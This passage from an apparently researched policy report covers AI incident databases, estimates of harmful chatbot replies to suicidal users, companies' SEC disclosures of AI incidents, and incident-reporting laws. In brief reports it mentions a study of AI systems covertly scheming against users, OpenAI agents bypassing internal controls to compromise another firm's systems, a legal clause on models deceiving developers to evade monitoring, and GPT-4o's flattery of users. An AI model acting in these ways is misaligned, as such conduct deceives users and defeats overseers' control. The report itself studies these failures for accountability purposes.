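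Deliberate misuse, which includes scams and political deepfakes, is the largest category, at 43% of the 9,001 entries. Most of the entries do not involve a chatbot giving a bad answer.

### The Gemini message as an entry

The AI Incident Database, for example, filed the news coverage of Gemini's threatening message to Vidhay Reddy under a single number, 845, which remains in the merged collection.

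Claude Opus 5.5 then read the record and the linked articles and labelled the incident, backing each label with a quotation. It named Google as the provider and recorded no deployer, because Reddy was using the chatbot privately. It classed the harm as psychological, the harmed party as an individual and the risk as exposure to toxic content. Allmendinger and colleagues needed these labels to compare incidents with companies' securities filings. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (kappa = 0.92).

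The labels are accurate, but they don't show who first noticed the message or who first published it, so readers have to go back to the articles to find out.

### Who discovered the failure

None of the three databases appears to have a field for who discovered a failure. The AI Incident Database records who submitted each report, but that is usually somebody who read about the failure in the news.

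Allmendinger and colleagues did not record who discovered each incident either, and one of their rules can obscure this. They count a journalist or researcher who tests a product already on the market as its deployer. An entry about speech recognition systems that made more errors with Black speakers therefore lists the Stanford researchers who exposed the problem as deployers. By the same rule, the staff who posed as 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT would also count as deployers.

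Their dates are slightly more useful. For 4,276 of the incidents, the sources gave a date when the harm began. Where the database had a separate date, it was a median of 117 days later, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 5 to 485 days. These gaps don't measure disclosure lag, because they start when the harm began. Their end point also varies, since the OECD monitor uses the date of the news report while the other two databases try to date the event itself.

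No published study seems to have categorized every incident in a database by who discovered it. Such a study would be feasible because the linked articles often identify who found the problem, and a language model could extract that information. The results would still cover only failures that became public.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to be recorded in a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm and recognise AI as the cause. A record must survive and reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. The table applies the filters to the Gemini message and to the hypothetical case of a companion chatbot user who gradually withdraws from friends over a year.

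| Filter | Gemini's message | Gradual withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm was obvious at once | There is no clear moment when harm begins |
| Attribution | The words came from Gemini | Relatives may blame depression or a new job |
| Recording | The family had screenshots and a working link | The evidence is spread over thousands of private messages |
| Disclosure and reporting | The student's sister posted it online | The user may enjoy the chatbot and see nothing to report |
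| Capture | American outlets covered it in English | There is no article to find |
| Scope | It was a single event with an identifiable victim | There may be no distinct event to enter |

A failure has to pass every filter to become an entry, so small disadvantages multiply. Suppose one failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another has a 30% chance. The first then has a 53% chance of becoming an entry, which is more than 700 times the second's chance of less than one in a thousand.

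The country and the type of victim also affect whether a failure is recorded. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody affected can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. They place court cases about biased algorithms somewhere between the failures most and least likely to be recorded, because court cases leave a record but take money and persistence to bring.

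The filters also change over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project published on the AI Incident Database's blog, grouped the database's news reports by subject. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018. By 2019 journalists were paying more attention to wider social effects, such as those of predictive policing, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged. The number of reports dipped in 2022, which the students attributed to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents.

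The database grew from 962 incidents in March 2025 to 1,366 a year later, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). This growth is just as ambiguous, because AI may have caused more harm per use, more people may have used it, or a larger share of incidents may have been reported. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In the merged collection, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have very many users and attract a lot of press coverage, so the count is weak evidence of whose chatbot is more dangerous.

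### Twelve entries and 4 million conversations

To separate these explanations, Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm and use independently for one kind of failure. They looked at conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 2025 entries were about individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, including one about OpenAI's own statement on suicidal users. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

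No public source counts the conversations themselves, so the researchers estimated the number in three steps:

1. **Users.** They took ChatGPT's weekly users, of whom about 18% were in the United States, and scaled the figure up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Conversations.** They applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and added up the weeks.
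3. **Bad replies.** They used OpenAI's test results for successive models to estimate how often ChatGPT responded badly. The rate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after GPT-5 came out, and 8% from October after an update.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

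The number of relevant conversations tripled while the share that went badly fell by nearly half, so the number that went badly still rose by about two-thirds. A reader needs both the number and the share to see that more people were getting bad responses without concluding that chatbots had become more dangerous.

The annual totals also hide a sharp change during 2025. By the study's figures, about 31,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024 (0.15% of 34 million users, multiplied by 60%). If use grew steadily through 2025, the weekly number would have reached roughly 150,000 in July. By December it would have fallen to about 29,000, even though chatbots had seven times as many American users as in January 2024. The total for 2025 was higher mainly because of the first seven months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single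 period.

The third step is the weakest. It takes OpenAI's test results from "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm and applies them to all conversations on those subjects. ChatGPT probably did better on the easier ones, so 4 million is probably too high. If the true failure rates were a tenth of those in the tests, the 2025 total would be 400,000. The trend would still hold if the error was similar in both years. There was also no test data for models before GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption.

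The estimate also depends heavily on the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025. It assumes that this rate held throughout both years, in the United States, and for every other chatbot. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Companion services such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, could have a very different rate. The figure counts people rather than conversations, so it misses anyone's second conversation in a week. It may leave out people who harm themselves without suicidal intent, which would make the estimate too low.

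Mengesha and colleagues have medium confidence in their finding that chatbots became safer per conversation. They ran a simulation in which the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the conversation figures by a factor of 1.5. In 59% of the runs, use rose while harm per conversation fell. In 10% both rose, and the rest were too close to classify. The error ranges were rough judgements, so the finding is more likely than not to be right, but far from certain.

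The 12 entries and the estimated 4 million bad responses count different things, so dividing one by the other would not give the share of failures that the database records. An entry can describe one death or a general warning about thousands of users. The language model's estimate of the harm described in the 12 entries ranged from 10,014 to 110,025 cases, nearly all from two of the broad accounts. Most of the 4 million bad responses presumably did not lead to an injury, and the database was never meant to list every poor reply. But even if the 4 million estimate were 100 times too high, there would have been 40,000 such conversations in 2025 and only six entries about individuals. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that harms this common and this private have to be measured through surveys and companies' own data.

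### Whether news reports can teach engineers anything

The founders of the AI Incident Database were inspired by aviation, where investigators publish detailed findings so the whole industry can avoid repeating a mistake. Critics argue that news articles cannot serve that purpose because they rarely explain why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to investigate an incident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as web browsers. The list includes logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Companies hold most of this information and may consider it sensitive.

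The criticism is largely right about the seventeen cases. An engineer who reads about the Gemini message learns that it happened but not why, because Google never published a cause. Engineers can learn more from the flattering GPT-4o update, but only because OpenAI explained how it had changed the training. Richards and colleagues mention a similar exception outside chatbots, a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind a fatal self-driving car crash. That study could draw on official investigators' reports, which most entries in the database lack.

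Better reporting rules would help but would not remove the problem. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may have kept inadequate logs or lost them, and that a customer may have modified the system in ways its developer cannot see. One of the database's optional labelling schemes deals with this by marking each technical cause as known or only possible. This is sensible, although a list of possible causes is much less useful to an engineer than an investigation.

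Richards and colleagues accept the criticism but defend the database because its news articles describe how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after a failure, and so can show who takes responsibility. They analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, with 4,743 attached reports, and looked closely at the 48 for which editors had tagged a response.

The editors had hoped that companies would offer explanations. Of the 163 reports tagged as responses, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and no company seemed to have submitted its own statement to the database. The rest were mostly quotes that journalists or regulators had obtained, or reactions from other people. The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate Gemini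 images. Both companies promised to improve but said little about what they had learned.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. One organisation was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents where the developer and deployer were both unknown, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with a response. The responses to deepfakes came from parents, schools and politicians, which helps explain the higher share. When fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, parents organised meetings and lawmakers proposed new offences.

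Richards and colleagues also found no case in which a large technology company responded to a failure of its language model when another business had deployed it, although such companies had sometimes responded to failures of their own chatbots. New York City's chatbot fits this pattern, since Microsoft declined to comment and the city had to answer for the errors.

Some of the other patterns are tentative. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations get better treatment than individual users. They base this partly on Microsoft, which published a blog post after Tay offended the public but opened an inquiry after a different failure harmed an organisation. Two incidents several years apart are not enough to establish the pattern. The tags may also miss some company statements, because editors depend on what people submit.

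The defence works best for questions about conduct after a failure became public, such as whether the company explained it or blamed the user.

### Collecting users' posts directly

Some researchers have tried to bypass journalists. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) draws on posts from X in which people shared their conversations with AI systems. The researchers were looking for systems that covertly worked against their users' wishes, but the same method could be used to find other failures.

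The researchers searched for posts that combined the name of an AI product or company with words describing the behaviour, and kept only those with an image or a link to a shared conversation. They used language models to help screen the posts, then scored the evidence in each one and merged reports of the same incident. They removed usernames before anyone reviewed the posts. In total, they analysed more than 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026.

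This approach can find a failure within minutes of a user posting it, whereas a database entry can take days or months. It also picks up technical failures that would not interest journalists. But the user still has to notice the failure, blame the AI and decide to post about it, so the method removes only the later filters. Many X users work with AI, so the site is a better source for faults in coding tools than for bad advice to teenagers. A search of X can miss even shocking messages. Sumedha Reddy, for example, posted her brother's conversation on Reddit.

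## What existing reporting duties have produced

Incident databases depend on people who choose to publicise a failure. US securities law, by contrast, requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, and companies that mislead investors can face legal action. Even so, companies have identified very few AI incidents in their filings. Reporting systems for mines, vehicles, medical devices and aviation collect much more, though the best evidence that reporting reduced injuries comes from mines.

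### Risks that matter to investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) file annual and quarterly reports, plus a current report when certain major events occur. They must disclose material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

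The same failure can therefore be material for one company and not for another. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice has a 10% chance of leading to a $50 million settlement, an expected cost of $5 million. That is a quarter of the annual profit of a company that makes $20 million, but only 0.005% of the profit of one that makes $100 billion, even though the harm to the user is the same. Materiality depends on more than expected cost, since investors may also worry about a scandal that costs little at first, but harm to a user still counts only if it could matter to an investor.

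*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 annual filings, found that the share of companies naming an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of these companies described the risk in general terms or gave few details of how they were dealing with it.

### Matching 1,901 incidents to filings

In November 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems went on to cause. They worked in three steps:

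1. From their merged collection of 9,001 incidents, they kept the 1,901 in which an SEC-registered company had provided or deployed the system and had made filings both before and after the incident. Most of the others involved no registered company.
2. They picked out the passages about AI in the companies' filings. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each passage with the type of risk it described, if any, using the same list of 24 types that it had used for the incidents.
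3. They checked whether the incident's risk type appeared in the filings in force when it began, and again in the next filing.

A person labelled 100 of the passages without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed closely (kappa = 0.89).

| When the company disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
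| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. The other disclosures described a type of risk and may include little about what happened.

In its annual report of January 2024, Alphabet warned that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", inaccuracies, discrimination and other problems. That November, Gemini told Vidhay Reddy to die. Both the warning and the message fall under the risk type "toxic content", so the study counts the incident as covered. In its next annual report, Alphabet repeated the warning and added violations of publicity rights to the list. An investor who read both passages would not have learned that Gemini had threatened anyone.

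The match is even weaker for Bing Chat's errors in long conversations. They count as covered because a Microsoft filing from January 2023 contained the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed."

Matching by type is reasonable, since a warning written before an incident can only name a kind of harm. Two AI models checked 94 of the covered incidents, and each found that the matched passage described the right kind of harm in 89. But by one model's count, 43 of those passages were general statements about a company's AI or concerned a different system. A stricter test would have found fewer matches, so the share of these incidents that was truly covered is probably well below half.

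Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures (an AI system malfunctioning, making an error or coming under attack) but for 2% of harms to society (such as disinformation, mass surveillance and damage to the news media). In the same month as the Gemini message, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings did not cover that type of risk before or afterwards. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that people who suffer discrimination or a privacy breach can complain or sue, which costs the company money, whereas a harm spread across the public rarely gives anyone a claim. They could not test this directly because they saw the filings but not the costs.

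The gap narrows but remains clear when the study sorts risks into seven broad categories instead of 24. A warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then also counts as a warning about damage to public information. Coverage of harms to society rises from 2% to about 42%, while coverage of system failures stays at 67%.

For chatbots, the category of overreliance and unsafe use may matter more than either of these. It covers people who trust or depend on a system too much, as some users of companion chatbots do. Tesla disclosed this risk for its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely did not disclose it for their chatbots.

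Coverage is improving. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident and did not disclose afterward. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, companies seem to have been reacting more to the arrival of ChatGPT than to their own failures. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, 94% were in 2023 or later, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

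Even when a company warns investors after an incident, something else may have prompted the warning. Snap named no AI harms in its February 2023 annual report. That August, its My AI chatbot unexpectedly posted an unintelligible image to Snapchat, and in October Snap told investors that its AI products might fail to perform as intended. But in the same passage, Snap mentioned that Britain's privacy regulator had just issued a preliminary enforcement notice about the chatbot, which seems a more likely reason for the new warning.

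### Four of 307 incidents

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026), Chincholikar and Chawla asked the stricter question of whether companies had identified the incidents themselves. They took 307 incidents involving 21 US-listed companies from the AI Incident Database and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

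Companies identified four of the 307 incidents (1.3%). For three more, they disclosed a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. For another 278, they used only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and just 84 of those cases covered both. No relevant disclosure was found for the remaining 22.

Most of the seven incidents that companies disclosed had cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million from winding down a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Companies disclosed none of the 57 incidents that involved errors by generative AI.

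The count of three legal cases is shaky because a second coder categorized all three differently, but the count of four is more reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no disclosures that their searches had missed, though a sample of that size could not rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%.

The two studies' figures, 1.3% and 1.7%, are similar but not independent, because both studies used the AI Incident Database. Neither study shows that a company broke the law, since a failure can be serious for the person it harms and still be immaterial to investors.

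The law also gives companies some reason to be vague. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, though the SEC can still act. Specific statements are riskier. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk after it had already happened.

### Private companies

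Neither study covered OpenAI, because it is a private company. OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI, all private at the time of the failures, are the main subjects of eleven of the seventeen cases. Securities law therefore could not have brought most of these cases to light, even if companies had disclosed every incident it covers.

Anthropic was also private until its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in an offering that the Associated Press described as the biggest ever. Like other listed companies, it now has to report material risks, and anyone will be able to compare its filings with the incidents in public databases. But its market value is more than $1 trillion, so it could probably treat many chatbot failures as immaterial.

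The SEC has declined to write separate disclosure rules for AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the SEC explain what counts as a material AI incident, and suggests examples such as systematic model failures and errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users might qualify if OpenAI were a listed company, but Gemini's message to one student almost certainly would not.

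### Reporting in four other industries

Other industries have reporting systems that do not depend on what investors would consider important:

| System | Who reports | Who reads the reports | What becomes public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety filings | SEC-registered mine owners, by law | Investors | Injuries, safety citations and danger orders | Injuries fell by about 13% relative to other mines |
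| Automated-vehicle crashes | Named manufacturers and operators, by law | The road safety regulator | Crash data, without some confidential details | Reports led to investigations, with no measured effect on crashes |
| Medical devices | Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals, by law; clinicians and patients, by choice | The medicines and devices regulator, and manufacturers | Individual reports | Reports contributed to alerts and recalls, but cannot show injury rates |
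| Aviation safety reports | Crews, controllers and others, by choice | NASA, which alerts the bodies able to act | Selected reports, without names | Reports influenced rules and training; nobody knows how many accidents they prevented |

**Mines.** The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires SEC-registered mine owners to include injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a current report when they receive an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. A government agency already published the same information on its website, so *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could measure the effect of also reporting it to investors.

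Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a comparison between mines whose owners were registered with the SEC and mines whose owners were not. Under Dodd-Frank's disclosure rules, citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%. Investors reacted to the filings. The median share-price change after a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when the company filed a current report than when the citation appeared only on the mine safety agency's website.

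*Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examines fines rather than publication. After a coal mine received a new type of citation, which carried a fine of up to $220,000, injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%. The two studies covered different groups of mines, so they do not establish which approach works better. They do suggest that publication can reduce injuries noticeably without the large loss of output that followed the fines.

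**Vehicles.** Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes if a self-driving or driver-assistance system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash in which somebody was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, and companies must file monthly reports that cover many minor crashes.

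The five days begin when the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA counts even an unverified news story, customer complaint or lawsuit as notice, so a company cannot delay its report until it has finished its own investigation.

NHTSA has reviewed thousands of reports and used them in many investigations, but it did not design the system to compare crash rates. It also has to limit the work involved, which it estimates at 19,208 hours a year. It narrowed the rules in 2025 and has since declined to add near misses because of the extra burden. Consumer Reports' *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised one of the cuts, which ended reporting of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed.

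The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database, MAUDE, of suspected problems with medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report to it, while clinicians and patients may choose to. *Polydioxanone implants*, a review of dissolvable surgical materials, notes that manufacturers must report, even without proof, when information "reasonably suggests" that a device contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned. The FDA can then issue a safety alert or a recall.

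Many problems never reach reporting systems. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered a device-related problem, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so they do not give an exact reporting rate, but they suggest that most professionals who had seen a problem had never reported one.

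The database also does not record how many people use each device. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* covers 1,016 problems with a magnetic rod for children's spines. The manufacturer did not release the number of patients, so the researchers added an estimate of 3,000 recent patients to an earlier figure of 3,000. With that total, there was about one reported problem for every six children. If 12,000 children had received the rods, the rate would be about one for every twelve.

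**Aviation.** In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill this gap, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

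The Aviation Safety Reporting Program is voluntary. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised that its own power to punish people would discourage them from reporting. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. Someone who reports within ten days can also avoid certain penalties, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains.

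NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA says the reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight, and to better training in how crews work together. It calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which covers another voluntary programme for pilots, concludes that the programme's data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed.

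### Which features would suit chatbots

NHTSA's broad definition of notice would work well for chatbots. Under a similar rule, Microsoft would have had notice of Bing's hostile replies as soon as Deepa Gupta complained, whether or not its representative understood her. Defining what a company must report would be harder. A crash or an air bag deployment is a clear physical event. A regulator could write comparable triggers for an alleged death or a data leak, but not easily for a user who slowly withdraws from friends.

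Harm in a private conversation is also easier to miss than a bird strike, which can leave a dent that a mechanic will find later. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, and note that at least ten smaller systems supplemented the main one. Chatbot reports could likewise come from doctors, teachers, relatives and the businesses that deploy the chatbots, each of whom might notice something the others miss.

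The medical-device rules sensibly require a report on reasonable suspicion and leave disputes about the cause for later. Investigators often cannot recover a failed implant, but a chatbot company can preserve the conversation along with a record of the model version and settings. The log would show exactly what the chatbot wrote, although both sides could still disagree about whether the conversation caused a death, as in the Raine case.

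How much a product is used matters just as much. Suppose one company reports 40 dangerous answers in 400 million conversations and another reports 10 in 20 million. The first company's rate is one in 10 million, and the second's is one in 2 million. Regulators cannot calculate such rates for many medical devices because they aren't told how many are in use. Chatbot companies can count their conversations automatically, so a reporting duty could require the total with little extra work. The rates would still be misleading if one company looked harder for dangerous answers than the other.

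Confidential reporting of the kind used in aviation would probably work better for chatbot companies' employees than for users, because a user who receives a bad answer has usually broken no rule and needs no immunity, while an employee who reports a problem may be risking their job. The staff who argued over the Tumbler Ridge account, or the testers who thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, could have used such a channel. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have filed a given report, because only a dozen people may know about a particular decision at an AI company.

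Immunity also conflicts with holding companies responsible. Wei and Heim found that few systems support both learning and accountability, because people report less freely to a body that may punish them. The aviation system partly avoids the conflict by excluding accidents and crimes from its protection. A chatbot equivalent could protect an employee who reports a near miss, while reports of deaths and serious injuries go to a regulator that can investigate.

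The mine-safety results would be the hardest to reproduce for chatbots. Inspectors had already visited the mines and issued citations, so the new rules only put existing records where investors would see them. No inspector independently counts dangerous chatbot answers, and a company that had to publish its own count could lower it by looking less carefully. Investors may also react less strongly, because a dangerous mine threatens a mining company's main business, while one chatbot's failures may barely affect the share price of a company as large as Alphabet.

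## Which failures current laws and proposals would bring to light

The EU and several US states have adopted reporting laws specifically for AI. Most concern catastrophes or serious harm to individuals, and under most, the reports go to officials who do not have to publish them. If the laws had applied at the time of six of the seventeen failures, companies would probably have had to report two to a regulator (Adam Raine's death and Grok's sexualised images), and the public would have learned almost nothing from the reports.

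### What each law requires

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developer | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider | National authority or AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Nothing required |
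| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised annual summary for lawmakers, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised annual summary for lawmakers, from 2028 |
| California's SB 243 | None, because the report is annual | Companion chatbot operator | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly, from July 2027 | Number of crisis referrals, and suicide protocols |
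| California's Adam's Law | Operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed | Companion chatbot operator | A parent | As soon as practicable, from July 2027 | Nothing about the case |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, education or access to essential services. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Until then, Article 73 has little to apply to. Even afterwards, a chatbot that people use for homework or company will usually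 fall outside the high-risk list.

The amendments also put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Any report about ChatGPT or Gemini would therefore go to the AI Office. A national authority would normally handle reports about a service like New York City's chatbot, which ran on another company's technology.

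The first dispute over Article 55 involved autonomous agents, not a chatbot's answers. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and began investigating. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, since it caused no deaths and arguably none of the other harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding. If the definition is this uncertain for a hack, companies will have plenty of room to argue about whether they must report a conversation that may have contributed to a suicide.

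### "Critical safety incidents" in California and New York

New York copied California's definition almost word for word. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- (a) Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and this results in death or injury.
- (b) A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
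- (c) Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- (d) A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evades human control. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

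The two states differ more on timing. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed the same period, but legislators negotiated it down to 72 hours and added a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A developer in New York therefore cannot wait until it is certain before reporting. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

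A shorter deadline only helps if an incident meets the law's definition. Illinois has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in any of the three states. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and may contain very little.

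### California's companion chatbot laws

SB 243 covers far more ordinary harm. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. ChatGPT plausibly fits, because the definition depends on what the system can do, not how the company markets it. Bots used only for customer service, like Air Canada's, fall outside the definition.

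From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The report may not include anything else. The state will post the data online, making this the only one of these reporting duties that regularly produces a public figure for each company.

A referral count includes only the times a safeguard worked. Suppose one chatbot talks to 10,000 suicidal users in a year and refers 9,000 of them to a hotline, once each, while another talks to 20,000 and also refers 9,000. Both companies would report 9,000 referrals, although the first chatbot missed 1,000 people and the second missed 11,000. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. Those messages could have added more than 100 to the company's count, which would not have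 included any dangerous answers ChatGPT gave in between.

California named its newer law, SB 1119, after Raine, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) includes the full text. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of a child's suicide or self-harm, the law requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. An operator that chooses the crisis line does not have to tell a parent.

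If the operator later knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in an exportable form. This would help families who cannot unlock a phone, and it would preserve evidence for a lawsuit. The operator does not have to tell the state or the public about the death.

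### Six cases under these laws

The next table assumes that each law was in force at the time and covered the place, the company and the model. This may overstate what the laws would have brought to light. For example, OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell whether it counts as a frontier model. The EU column uses the definition of a serious incident, which applies under both articles.

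| Case | EU serious incident? | Critical safety incident? | California's chatbot laws | What the public would have learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Probably not. Clause (a) requires death or serious harm to health | No. Clause (d) covers deceiving the developer, not flattering users | No report. SB 243 covers only crisis referrals and suicide protocols | Nothing |
| March 2023 data leak | Arguable. Clause (c) covers breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, but the bug was outside the model | No. Clause (a) covers model weights, not users' data | No report, for the same reason | Nothing |
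| Meta's chatbot rules | No. A document is not an "incident or malfunctioning" | No. Clauses (a) to (d) all require an event involving a model | No report, though Adam's Law bans simulated romantic interest in a child | Possibly something from an audit |
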